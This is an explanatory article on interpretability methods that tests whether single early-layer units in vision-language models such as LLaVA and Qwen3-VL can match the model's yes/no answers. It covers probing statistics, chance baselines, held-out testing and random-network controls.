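# Whether a single neuron in a language model's early layers can carry its answer

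## Layers, neurons and answers: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen similar layers. A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. When asked whether a photograph contains a dog, it normally produces its answer after every layer has run. In *Taking Shortcuts for Categorical VQA Using Super Neurons*, Musacchio, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reported that comparing a single number inside such a model with a threshold can give answers to questions of this kind that are about as good as the whole model's. They found some of these numbers in the model's first layer.

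How surprising it is for a single early-layer neuron to carry a model's answer depends on which neuron it is, which layer it is in, where in the text its value is read, and what it means for that value to carry an answer. A single yes/no question can illustrate all four.

### One question through the stack

A model might be asked, "Is there a dog in the image?" This wording follows POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. In LLaVA-v1.5-7b, one of the models that Musacchio and colleagues studied, each vector has 4,096 entries and the language model has 32 layers.

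The looked-up vector is the start of a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. There is one such total per token position, and every layer adds to it twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update roughly as follows, with $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

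$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

(The formulas omit a rescaling step that modern models apply before each of the two blocks.)

Only the attention term moves information from one position to another. It is a sum over attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at positions up to and including $i$, with weights that depend on the vectors, and passes the result through a learned matrix. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on each position separately.

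Position $i$ can only hold information about tokens up to and including $i$. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how a causal mask keeps each prompt token from attending to anything after it. If the image comes before the question, the position that holds the dog's ear cannot contain information about whether the user asked for a dog or a bicycle. Only positions from the word "dog" onwards can combine the image with the question. The last prompt position has access to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first token of its answer there.

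It does so with one more matrix. The model multiplies the final vector at the last prompt position, $x_n^L$, by an "unembedding" matrix with one column per vocabulary token, and gets one score, or logit, per token. For a yes/no question only two columns matter much, $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}) = x_n^L \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

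If the difference is positive (and no third token scores higher than both), the model answers "Yes". Since $x_n^L$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, the difference is also a sum, with one term for the starting vector, one for each head in each layer, and one for each MLP. So a component in layer 3 can affect the answer directly, by adding something along $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, or indirectly, by changing what the layers above it compute.

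### Two kinds of "neuron"

Most current language models use a gated MLP. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as users of the commonest version, SwiGLU:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative inputs and approaches $z$ for large positive ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracket is a long vector, and each of its entries is an MLP neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a single neuron by three weight vectors. The neuron reads from $x$ with two of them, $g_u$ and $p_u$, which give it the value $a_u = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot p_u)$. It writes with the third, $w_u$, by adding $a_u w_u$ to the residual stream. A gated neuron's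 value can be positive or negative because $x \cdot p_u$ can have either sign.

Unlike a neuron, a residual coordinate is one entry of the running total, such as entry 1,207 of $x_n^3$. It is the sum of that entry in the starting vector, in every head's output and in every neuron's $a_u w_u$ from layers 1 to 3. A single coordinate therefore already includes a weighted sum over thousands of MLP neurons, with weights learned in training.

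Researchers use the word "neuron" both for values that come straight out of a nonlinearity and for coordinates of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the first kind and use "unit" or "dimension" for other values. Musacchio and colleagues call all their values neurons, but in their notation each layer supplies one vector as wide as the token vectors, so a Super Neuron is a residual coordinate. "Scalar unit" can safely refer to either kind of value at one layer and one token position.

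Ferrando and colleagues give a decent argument for expecting a single MLP neuron to mean something by itself. Suppose a network computes $xW_1W_2$ with no nonlinearity in between. We can rotate the middle vector by a matrix $O$ and undo the rotation afterwards without changing the output, since $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. The rotation completely changes the individual entries of the middle vector, so there was nothing special about those entries. With an entry-by-entry nonlinearity in the middle, undoing the rotation no longer restores the output. The axes become "privileged", which creates some pressure during training to line up meaningful features with them.

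The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on it, so the argument doesn't apply there, but its axes may still not be arbitrary in practice. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites earlier findings that the stream has no preferred axes before training but develops some during training, when certain coordinates end up with statistics systematically unlike the rest. An informative residual coordinate is therefore possible, but these findings are far from enough reason to expect one for dogs.

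Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, a residual stream 3,584 wide, and 18,944 MLP neurons per layer (Zhou, 2026, *FearCaut-Qwen*). Across all layers, a single token position therefore has about 100,000 residual coordinates and 530,000 MLP neurons as candidates.

A classifier built on an attention head or a whole layer needs more fitting than one built on a scalar unit. A head's output is a vector, so the classifier has to compare it with something, such as the head's average output on known "yes" and known "no" examples. A whole layer has thousands of numbers at each position, and the usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier trained on a weighted sum of all of them. With a scalar unit, the only choices are which unit to use, where to put the threshold, and which side of it means "yes".

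### Prefill and the decode step

Generating an answer takes several passes through the stack, and a unit's value depends on which pass it comes from. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write the two kinds of pass compactly. Let $X$ be the prompt, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the answer tokens, and $\mathcal{C}$ a cache of intermediate results that attention heads need again:

$$(y_1, \mathcal{C}_n) = \mathcal{F}(X, \varnothing) \qquad\qquad (y_2, \Delta\mathcal{C}) = \mathcal{F}(y_1, \mathcal{C}_n)$$

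The left-hand pass is prefill. The model processes the whole prompt through all layers, with all positions in parallel, and outputs the first answer token. The right-hand pass is the first decode step. The model takes $y_1$, the token it has just produced, as input and outputs the next token. For the dog question, prefill produces "Yes", which then enters at the bottom of the stack as input.

"The activation at the first generated token" is ambiguous. It could mean the activation at the last prompt position, where the model is still computing "Yes", or at the next position, where "Yes" is the input. In the second case, layer 1 is early in its own pass, but the model has already completed a full pass through every layer, and the input vector contains the result.

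Zhou measured how much the probe's position matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the emotion in a photograph from four options, so guessing scores 0.250. At layer 0, before any layer has contributed, a linear probe at the last prompt position scored exactly 0.250, because every prompt ends in the same token. At the first answer token, still at layer 0, the probe scored 0.661, close to the model's own score of 0.657 on held-out emotion images. The probe's input at that position already contained the model's answer. Anyone who overlooked the change of position would wrongly conclude that the network recognises emotions before its first layer.

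### Where the image comes in, and what counts as early

A vision-language model converts an image into vectors, called image tokens, which its language model processes in the same way as text tokens. A separate network, the vision encoder, first divides the image into patches and computes features for each patch. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which uses one learned matrix to map those features to vectors of the same size as the word vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5.

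Qwen3-VL, the other model family in the Super Neurons experiments, feeds image features into the language model at several depths. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one token, which enters at the bottom as in LLaVA. The model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model, a method called DeepStack. Some of the image features therefore have not yet been added when layer 1 runs.

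A layer number means little without the model's total number of layers, so it helps to express depth as a percentage. Layer 1 is 3% of the way up both a 32-layer model and the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-4b. "Early" and "shallow" have no official cut-off, but the first quarter is a reasonable convention, which gives layers 1 to 8 out of 32, or 1 to 7 out of 28. For comparison, Zhou's emotion probe at the last prompt position did best at layer 22 of 28 (79%), with a score of 0.714.

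These fractions leave out the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by the figures in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and the language model 32. Counted from the pixels, the language model's first layer is number 25 of 56, which is 45% of the way through. A first-layer unit that responds to dogs is much less odd when two dozen layers of image processing come before it. (It still has to respond to the *question*, and the vision encoder in LLaVA never receives the question.)

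### Readable, matching, causal

"The answer is in this unit" can mean three different things.

The weakest claim is that the correct answer can be read from the neuron. To test this, a researcher can choose the neuron and its threshold using one set of labelled questions, the probing set, and then measure accuracy on held-out questions without changing either choice. This test doesn't use the model's own output.

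A different claim is that the unit matches the model's answer, including the wrong ones. Here the test is the agreement rate, which for one unit and $N$ questions is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{unit's answer}_n = \text{model's answer}_n\big]$$

Musacchio and colleagues average the same quantity over many units at once. High agreement between a unit and the model means less when both are usually right, so the informative questions are the ones the model gets wrong. If the unit and the model each score 90% on yes/no questions, they agree at least 80% of the time even if they never make the same mistake.

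The last claim is that the unit helps to cause the answer. Accuracy and agreement cannot establish this, however high they are, because a probe, as Zhou puts it, "can read information the model never uses". The test has to be an intervention in which one changes the unit's value, lets the rest of the network run, and measures the effect on the logits. Zhou distinguishes necessity (removing something impairs a behaviour) from sufficiency (adding something produces the behaviour). When Zhou set 256 selected MLP neurons to zero, the share of fear images the model recognised fell by 0.129, while the average for the other three emotions changed by 0.005. Zeroing matched control neurons did almost nothing, and without that comparison it would be hard to tell a specific effect from general damage.

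A neuron can carry the correct answer without contributing to the model's answer. Suppose an MLP neuron in layer 3 is positive at the last prompt position when the photograph contains a dog and negative when it doesn't. On 100 held-out dog questions, the neuron is right 94 times and the model 95 times. They share one mistake, so they agree on 91 questions. Setting the neuron to zero on all 100 questions changes no logit, even in the third decimal place, because its output vector $w_u$ points in a direction that no later layer reads and is perpendicular to $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$. The model detects dogs using other neurons.

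DeepStack-style vision-language models receive a picture in two places, as image tokens at the bottom of the stack and as features added at later layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and gave the new version to only one of these entries. The original DeepStack model changed 63% of its answers about the object's colour when only the later features differed, and 5% when only the bottom tokens did. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B showed the reverse pattern, changing 65–74% of their answers for the bottom entry and none for the later ones. In the original DeepStack model, a unit inside layer 1 has access only to the bottom copy of the picture. It might well read the colour correctly from that copy, yet the model mostly takes its colour answers from the other one. In normal use both entries receive the same photograph,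 so accuracy would not reveal this.

Failed interventions can also mislead. Suppose twenty neurons carry the same dog signal and the later layers use all of them. Removing one takes away a twentieth of the signal, probably too little to turn any "Yes" into a "No", even though that neuron contributed to the answer. So it is better to record the logits as well as the final answer. Du and colleagues tracked the gap between the log-probabilities of the two candidate colours. In all four models they tested this way, slightly washing out the colours at the bottom entry strengthened the later features' effect on that gap. Accuracy on the same washed-out images stayed at 100% when the entries did not conflict.

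## Turning one number into a classifier, and allowing for luck

Turning a single unit's output into a yes/no classifier takes a few lines of code and no training. Judging the result is harder, because a model has so many units that some will match any list of answers fairly well by chance.

### The procedure

LLaVA-v1.5-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 residual coordinates each, so there are 131,072 candidates at a single token position. Musacchio and colleagues search them roughly as follows.

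1. Collect labelled yes/no questions and split them into a probing set and a held-out set. The probing set usually has 3,000 questions, half of them with the answer "yes".
2. Run the model on every probing question and record all coordinates at one chosen position. This gives a table with 3,000 rows and 131,072 columns.
3. Compare every entry with a threshold α. A value above α counts as "yes", and anything else as "no".
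4. Score each column against the correct answers.
5. Keep the best column, or every column that scores above some cut-off.
6. Run the model on the held-out questions, apply the same threshold to the same coordinates, and score them again. If there are several, average their answers or take a majority vote.

Multiple-choice questions need an extra step, turning each option into its own yes/no question ("Is it a bell pepper?"). Researchers had already used nearly the same method on text-only models, under the names "skill neurons" and "sparse probing".

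Musacchio and colleagues set the threshold α to 0 for every unit. Across 3,000 random questions in the POPE format, the average activation was 0.0083. When they tried thresholds from −3 to 3 on VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs), the best unit was most accurate with a threshold near zero. A shared threshold keeps the method simple, but it rules out units whose values all lie on one side of zero and units with high values for "no", although reversing the rule would make the latter just as useful. The alternative is to fit a threshold for each unit, for example halfway between its averages on "yes" and "no" questions.

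### Which score to rank by

Accuracy is the obvious score for step 4, and there are at least three others. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" questions that the unit catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random "yes" question produces a higher value than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last option is the difference between the unit's mean values on "yes" and "no" questions, either raw or divided by the standard deviation within each class, which gives d′ ("d-prime").

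These scores can differ greatly for the same unit. The table lists them all for three invented units, assuming normally distributed values and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions.

| Unit | Mean on "no" | Mean on "yes" | Standard deviation | Accuracy at α = 0 | F1 at α = 0 | AUROC | Raw difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 0.98 | 3 | 3 |
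| C | −10 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 0.64 | 20 | 0.5 |

Unit B separates the classes best, but a search by accuracy with a threshold of zero would reject it. The raw difference is largest for C, the worst of the three, only because C's values are large. Residual coordinates differ a lot in scale, so the raw difference is a poor way to compare them. AUROC and d′ both rank B first, but using B as a classifier still requires fitting a threshold.

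F1 can also mislead, because a unit can score well by always answering "yes". Unit B gets 67% because its value is above zero on almost every question, and answering "yes" to everything on a balanced set gives a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Musacchio and colleagues had a similar problem with questions about whether one object blocks the view of another. When they chose LLaVA's units by accuracy and averaged their predictions, held-out accuracy was 64.5%. When they chose by F1, it was 25.6%, with a recall of 98.4%. The reported precision and recall imply that the units chosen by F1 answered "yes" to nearly 90% of the held-out questions, although "yes" was correct for only about 15% of them.

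### The same recipe with attention heads

*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sparse Attention Vectors, a method that builds classifiers from whole attention heads. The Super Neurons method adapts it.

They start from about 20 labelled examples per class and record every head's output vector at the last prompt position. For each head they average the vectors of each class $c$, which gives a "centroid" $\mu_c$. The head then assigns a question with output vector $h$ to the class whose centroid points in the most similar direction:

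$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \frac{h \cdot \mu_c}{\|h\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

They count how many of the labelled examples each head gets right, keep the 20 best heads, and classify new questions by majority vote among those 20.

With two classes, this is also a threshold on a single number. The length of $h$ cancels out, so the answer is "yes" whenever

$$h \cdot \left(\frac{\mu_{\text{yes}}}{\|\mu_{\text{yes}}\|} - \frac{\mu_{\text{no}}}{\|\mu_{\text{no}}\|}\right) > 0$$

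The number is now a weighted sum, with weights estimated from the examples. LLaVA-v1.5-7b has 1,024 heads, and each head's output has 128 entries. The total is again 131,072 numbers, but the search has far fewer candidates and has to fit 128 weights for each.

Mitra and colleagues tested two models with about seven billion parameters each. The table gives some accuracies for one of them, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Here it used the same examples.

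| Benchmark | Model's own answers | LoRA | Sparse Attention Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHaluBench (is a claim about the image hallucinated?) | 34.7% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard (is the image or instruction harmful?) | 31.4% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| BLINK (visual perception puzzles) | 45.0% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| VizWiz (is the question answerable?) | 60.4% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images, four options) | 66.5% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

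The two largest gains are on MHaluBench and VLGuard, which have two labels each. Random guessing would score 50%, and the model's own answers score well below that. A model can do worse than chance if it interprets the labels differently from the benchmark or strongly favours one answer. Forty labelled examples would fix either problem, so I wouldn't attribute all of a 46-point gain to hidden knowledge. On the other model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the method gained nothing on VizWiz (68.3% with and without it), while LoRA reached 70.8%.

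The weights don't seem to need careful fitting. Mitra and colleagues replaced the centroids with a small network trained on the same heads' outputs and got 82.5% on MHaluBench and 83.1% on EuroSAT, slightly better than the centroids on one and slightly worse on the other. Classifying by the nearest labelled examples did much worse on MHaluBench, at 53.0%.

The token position mattered far more. In a supplementary experiment, Mitra and colleagues took the head outputs from the first, middle or last token of the prompt. Accuracy was 49.4%, 49.8% and 80.8% respectively on MHaluBench, and 24.9%, 82.7% and 86.7% on EuroSAT. Chance-level scores are expected for the first token, because the causal mask stops it from attending to anything later in the prompt. My guess is that the middle token usually falls among the image tokens. That would be enough for classifying satellite pictures, but a hallucination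 question also depends on the claim, which comes later.

### How much one number can do

A head can combine 128 numbers, but a scalar unit has only one. How well that number can separate two classes depends on how far apart the classes are.

Suppose that a unit's values on "no" questions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that its values on "yes" questions have a higher mean $\mu_1$ and the same $\sigma$. If both answers are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the means, where the two bell curves cross. (Moving it to the right corrects some "no" questions but loses more "yes" questions, because the "yes" curve is higher there.) Each mean is then half of d′ away from the threshold, measured in standard deviations, so

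$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The best single unit that Musacchio and colleagues found for POPE in LLaVA scored 92.5% on the probing set. Since $\Phi(1.44) \approx 0.925$, that unit needs a d′ of about 2.9, which is a large value for one coordinate. With balanced classes, the answer accounts for a fraction $(d'^2/4)/(1 + d'^2/4)$ of the unit's variance across questions, or about two thirds here. All other differences between photographs and between questions can account for only the remaining third. Real activations aren't exactly normal, so these numbers are only a guide.

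A whole layer can have a large d′ without any of its coordinates having one. Suppose the coordinates are independent given the answer, and coordinate $i$ has separation $d'_i$. The best weighted sum gives it the weight $d'_i/\sigma_i$. The class means of that sum differ by $\sum d_i'^2$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sum d_i'^2}$, so

$$d'_{\text{layer}} = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i'^2}$$

A linear probe on a layer with a total d′ of 3 can reach 93.3% accuracy. If all 4,096 coordinates contribute equally, each has a d′ of 3/64, or about 0.047, and on its own reaches only 50.9% accuracy, barely better than chance.

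The shares are unlikely to be perfectly equal. If the direction that separates "yes" from "no" were random relative to the axes, the largest share among 4,096 coordinates would be only about four times the typical one, and the best unit would reach about 54%.

So a unit that scores over 90% is evidence that either training concentrated the answer in a few coordinates, or the coordinates aren't independent and many of them carry copies of the same signal and the same errors.

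Copying is also the reason that combining good units often adds little. Suppose $K$ units have the same d′, and the noise in any two of them has correlation $\rho$. Averaging their values gives

$$d'_K = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}$$

With $\rho = 0$, averaging 20 units multiplies $d'$ by 4.5. With $\rho = 0.9$, it multiplies $d'$ by only 1.05, which raises accuracy from 92.5% to 93.5%. Adding more units doesn't help much, because the average's $d'$ can never exceed a single unit's $d'$ divided by $\sqrt{\rho}$, which here still gives an accuracy of about 93.5%.

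If 21 independent units were each right 92.5% of the time, their majority vote would be wrong less than once in ten million questions. Three independent units at 90% would reach 97%. On held-out POPE questions, the units that Musacchio and colleagues selected from LLaVA got 90.9% by majority vote, so they must make mostly the same mistakes. The number of Super Neurons in a model is therefore a poor measure of how much separate evidence there is. Mitra and colleagues saw the same thing with heads, 20 of which gave nearly all the accuracy that larger numbers did.

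### The luckiest of 131,072 coins

If no unit contained any information and each one independently gave "yes" or "no" at random, a unit's accuracy on $N$ questions would have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. That is 0.9 percentage points for 3,000 questions, 1.6 points for 942 and 7.9 points for 40. The largest of 131,072 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.45 standard deviations above the mean. For 40 questions the normal approximation is poor in the tail, so counting coin-flip sequences exactly is better.

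All three sizes occur in the Super Neurons work. Most of the probing sets have 3,000 questions, VizWiz has only 942 with a yes/no answer, and Musacchio and colleagues used 40 to compare their method with Sparse Attention Vectors on equal terms. The last column of the table gives the score a unit needs to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of candidates.

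| Probing questions | Expected best score by luck alone | Score needed after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 54% | about 54.5% |
| 942 | about 57% | about 58% |
| 40 | 33 or 34 right (83–85%) | 36 right (90%) |

With 40 questions, about 146 of these uninformative units would score 75% or more by chance. Anyone who looked only at the probing scores would mistake them for specialized units.

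The number of candidates matters much less than the number of questions. Searching four times as many units, roughly the number of MLP neurons at one position in a model of this size, raises the best score from luck alone on 3,000 questions from 54.1% to 54.3%. Allowing backwards units doubles the candidates and raises that score even less.

Real units are correlated, which lowers the best lucky score. If they came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be only 13,107 separate coins, and the best would score about 53.6% on 3,000 questions. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of units above 75% on 40 questions, which would still be 146. But the lucky units would come in groups of ten, so the standard deviation of the count between experiments would be about 38 instead of 12. The scores of units that give "yes" on nearly every question also vary less than those of coins,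 since they must be close to 50% on a balanced set.

A score of 92.5% on 3,000 POPE questions is more than 46 standard deviations above chance, too high to explain by luck in picking the best unit. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, LLaVA's best unit scored 54.4% on the probing set, almost exactly what the luckiest of 131,072 coins would score. The selected units got about 51.5% on held-out questions.

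Luck can also inflate the best unit's score when all the units are good. Suppose 1,000 units each have a true accuracy of 90%, with independent errors. On 3,000 questions, their measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of 0.55 points, and the best will score about 91.8%, nearly two points above its true accuracy. The best single unit for POPE beat LLaVA's own answers by 1.8 points on the probing set. Selection could produce a lead of that size from units that are no better than the model, so we can't tell from the probing set whether any single unit outperforms it.

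### Held-out questions

The standard remedy is step 6 of the procedure. Only one candidate is left after the search, so fresh questions give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. A coin that got 34 out of 40 right will score about 50% on new questions. A unit with a true accuracy of 90% will score within about one point of that on most sets of 3,000 questions. In the comparison with only 40 probing examples, the selected Super Neurons scored 60.2% on held-out VizWiz questions, and the Sparse Attention Vectors scored 51.8%. Both scores are far below the 85% that a lucky coin can get on the 40 examples.

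Scoring heads requires held-out data for a different reason. When Mitra and colleagues score a head, each labelled example is included in the centroid for its own class and pulls that centroid towards itself. Suppose a head's 128 entries were independent noise. With 20 examples per class, an example would be more similar to its own centroid than to the other by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and the head would get about 96% of the labelled examples right. Real entries are correlated, which shrinks the effect. With ten effectively independent entries, the head would get about 69% right. This inflation makes the ranking of the heads noisier than necessary, but it doesn't affect the reported test scores, which come from new questions. Leaving each example out of its own centroid would remove the problem.

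Held-out data corrects for lucky choices only if those choices were made without it. Musacchio and colleagues tried several values for the cut-off in step 5, the lowest three points below the best unit's score, and they don't say which questions they used to pick among them. If they used the held-out questions, some of the reported score would be luck. For a benchmark the size of POPE, I'd expect this to add half a point at most, since the best of four independent results lies only about one standard deviation above the average. But several of the reported gains over the model are smaller than that.

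### Random labels

A classifier can pass a held-out test and still say little about the network, if the classifier itself did the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they made a "control task" by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" drew tag 17, every occurrence of "cat" had tag 17, whatever the sentence. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

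$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

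They also found that selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the raw words, so a probe there can rely more on the word's identity. A good score in an early layer may therefore come from the input being easy to read there.

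A threshold on one coordinate has no weights, so it can't memorise a vocabulary. But searching for the best unit can still raise the score by luck, so the control has to include the search. The simplest control is to shuffle the 3,000 labels, run the whole procedure again and record the best score. This replaces the imaginary coins with the real units, including all their correlations.

Assigning random labels by word is a harsher test. Suppose the questions name 80 different objects, and each object is randomly assigned one answer, so that "yes" is correct for every question about dogs and "no" for every question about bicycles. A unit whose value depends only on the object's name is then effectively tested on 80 questions rather than 3,000, and the best of 131,072 independent units of this kind would score about 75%. Testing on held-out questions wouldn't reveal that this score was luck,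 because they name the same 80 objects. With the real labels, predicting the answer from the object's name works to the extent that some objects are present more often than others.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on the random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. A word's vector contains the word's identity, so high accuracy on a control task can reflect information in the network as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

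Mitra and colleagues ran something close to a random-label control, though they didn't describe it as one. They replaced some of the 20 examples per class with wrong ones. On MHaluBench, accuracy was 81.9% with 5 wrong examples, about the same as with none, and 50.3% with 10. MHaluBench has two classes, so when half the examples in each are wrong, the labels carry no information and a sound method should fall to chance, as this one did. EuroSAT has four classes, so 10 correct examples out of 20 still outnumber those from any single wrong class, and accuracy only fell to 79.0%.

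A control can also randomise the direction instead of the labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) does both for probes built from a difference of class means, and reports that the two kinds of control differ more in their spread than in their averages. For scalar units, the matching test is to rotate the residual stream at random and search the new axes. If the best rotated coordinate does as well as the best original one, the original axes were not special. By the earlier calculation, if the signal has a total d′ of 3, the best rotated coordinate should score around 54%. One exception is a coordinate with by far the largest variance in the layer, because it would dominate most rotated axes too.

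### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places and didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and deeper ones. It proposes running the full analysis on a network with random weights, where any mechanism the analysis finds must be an illusion.

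The test works for any method that produces a score. Compute the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, repeat the analysis on $B$ randomised networks, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. For scalar units, $T$ must be the best unit's score after a complete search, because searching many units can turn up a high score by luck.

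The paper applies this to BERT, a text model, with 1,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Linear probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none of them was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, although the later layers showed a rising trend. Probes on a random network can classify reviews because its layers preserve information from the input. Even random weights give each word its own vector, and the average of those vectors still reflects which words a review contains, so a linear probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review.

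Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the network has computed from what was already there. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT stayed above the random baseline. For the locations of places, the word vectors of the small model Pythia-160m explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had run. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model did clearly better than them only in its later layers.

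This problem affects single units less than linear probes, because random layers tend to scatter information over all coordinates. A probe can then do well while each unit scores about 51%. The task matters too. The paper suggests testing something that a linear probe can't read directly from the tokens, and object questions come close to that. The answer is "yes" when the question mentions a dog and the photograph contains one, but neither predicts the answer by itself if the questions are balanced for each object, so some layer has to combine them.

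Musacchio and colleagues tested whether their units depend on the combination of image and question. When they shuffled the images among the POPE questions, the accuracy of LLaVA's selected units fell from 90.9% to about 60%. So most of the score requires the right picture, and the ten points above chance suggest that some questions can be answered from their wording alone. They don't report a comparison with a randomised network. The most informative comparison for a claim about the language model's first layer would keep the trained vision encoder and its connector, randomise only the language model's layers, and repeat the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that controls of this kind need no retraining, and that several take no more compute than a single pass through the model.

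## The 2026 experiment that read answers from the first layer

In March 2026, Musacchio and colleagues ran this search on LLaVA-v1.5-7b and the newer, smaller Qwen3-VL-4b, using seven sets of questions. Groups of selected coordinates did about as well as the models on most of the seven sets, and on one benchmark, coordinates from the first layer were enough. As of October 2026, there appears to be no revised version of the paper, no public code and no independent replication.

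### Seven sets of questions

Qwen3-VL-4b has 36 layers and a residual stream 2,560 wide, so it has 92,160 candidates, compared with LLaVA's 131,072.

POPE and InstaOrder both use photographs from a collection called COCO. InstaOrder supplies two of the seven sets, one about occlusion (is the dog obstructing the bicycle?) and the other about depth (is the dog in front of the bicycle, from the viewer's perspective?). Musacchio and colleagues kept only the yes/no questions from VizWiz and CLEVR. The last two sets, A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, are multiple-choice. A-OKVQA requires some knowledge of the world as well as the picture, and ScienceQA covers high-school science.

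A-OKVQA has four options per question. When each option becomes a separate yes/no question, a model that always answers "no" is 75% accurate without identifying the correct option.

For each set, Musacchio and colleagues kept every coordinate that scored within some margin of the best one. They tried margins of up to three points, in steps of one point for LLaVA and a tenth of a point for Qwen.

The researchers chose 3,000 probing questions after comparing several sizes by their scores on the held-out questions, so the held-out questions influenced at least one setting. The effect is probably small, though it matters for gains of a point or less. More data generally helped, and the units outperformed the model with a little over 100 examples, but performance fell at 5,000.

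### The best single units

On the probing questions, the best single unit was more accurate than the model on every benchmark. For POPE in LLaVA, the unit scored 92.5% and the model 90.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. LLaVA's best POPE and VizWiz units are still far more accurate than the best of many random guessers would be, but its best CLEVR unit is not.

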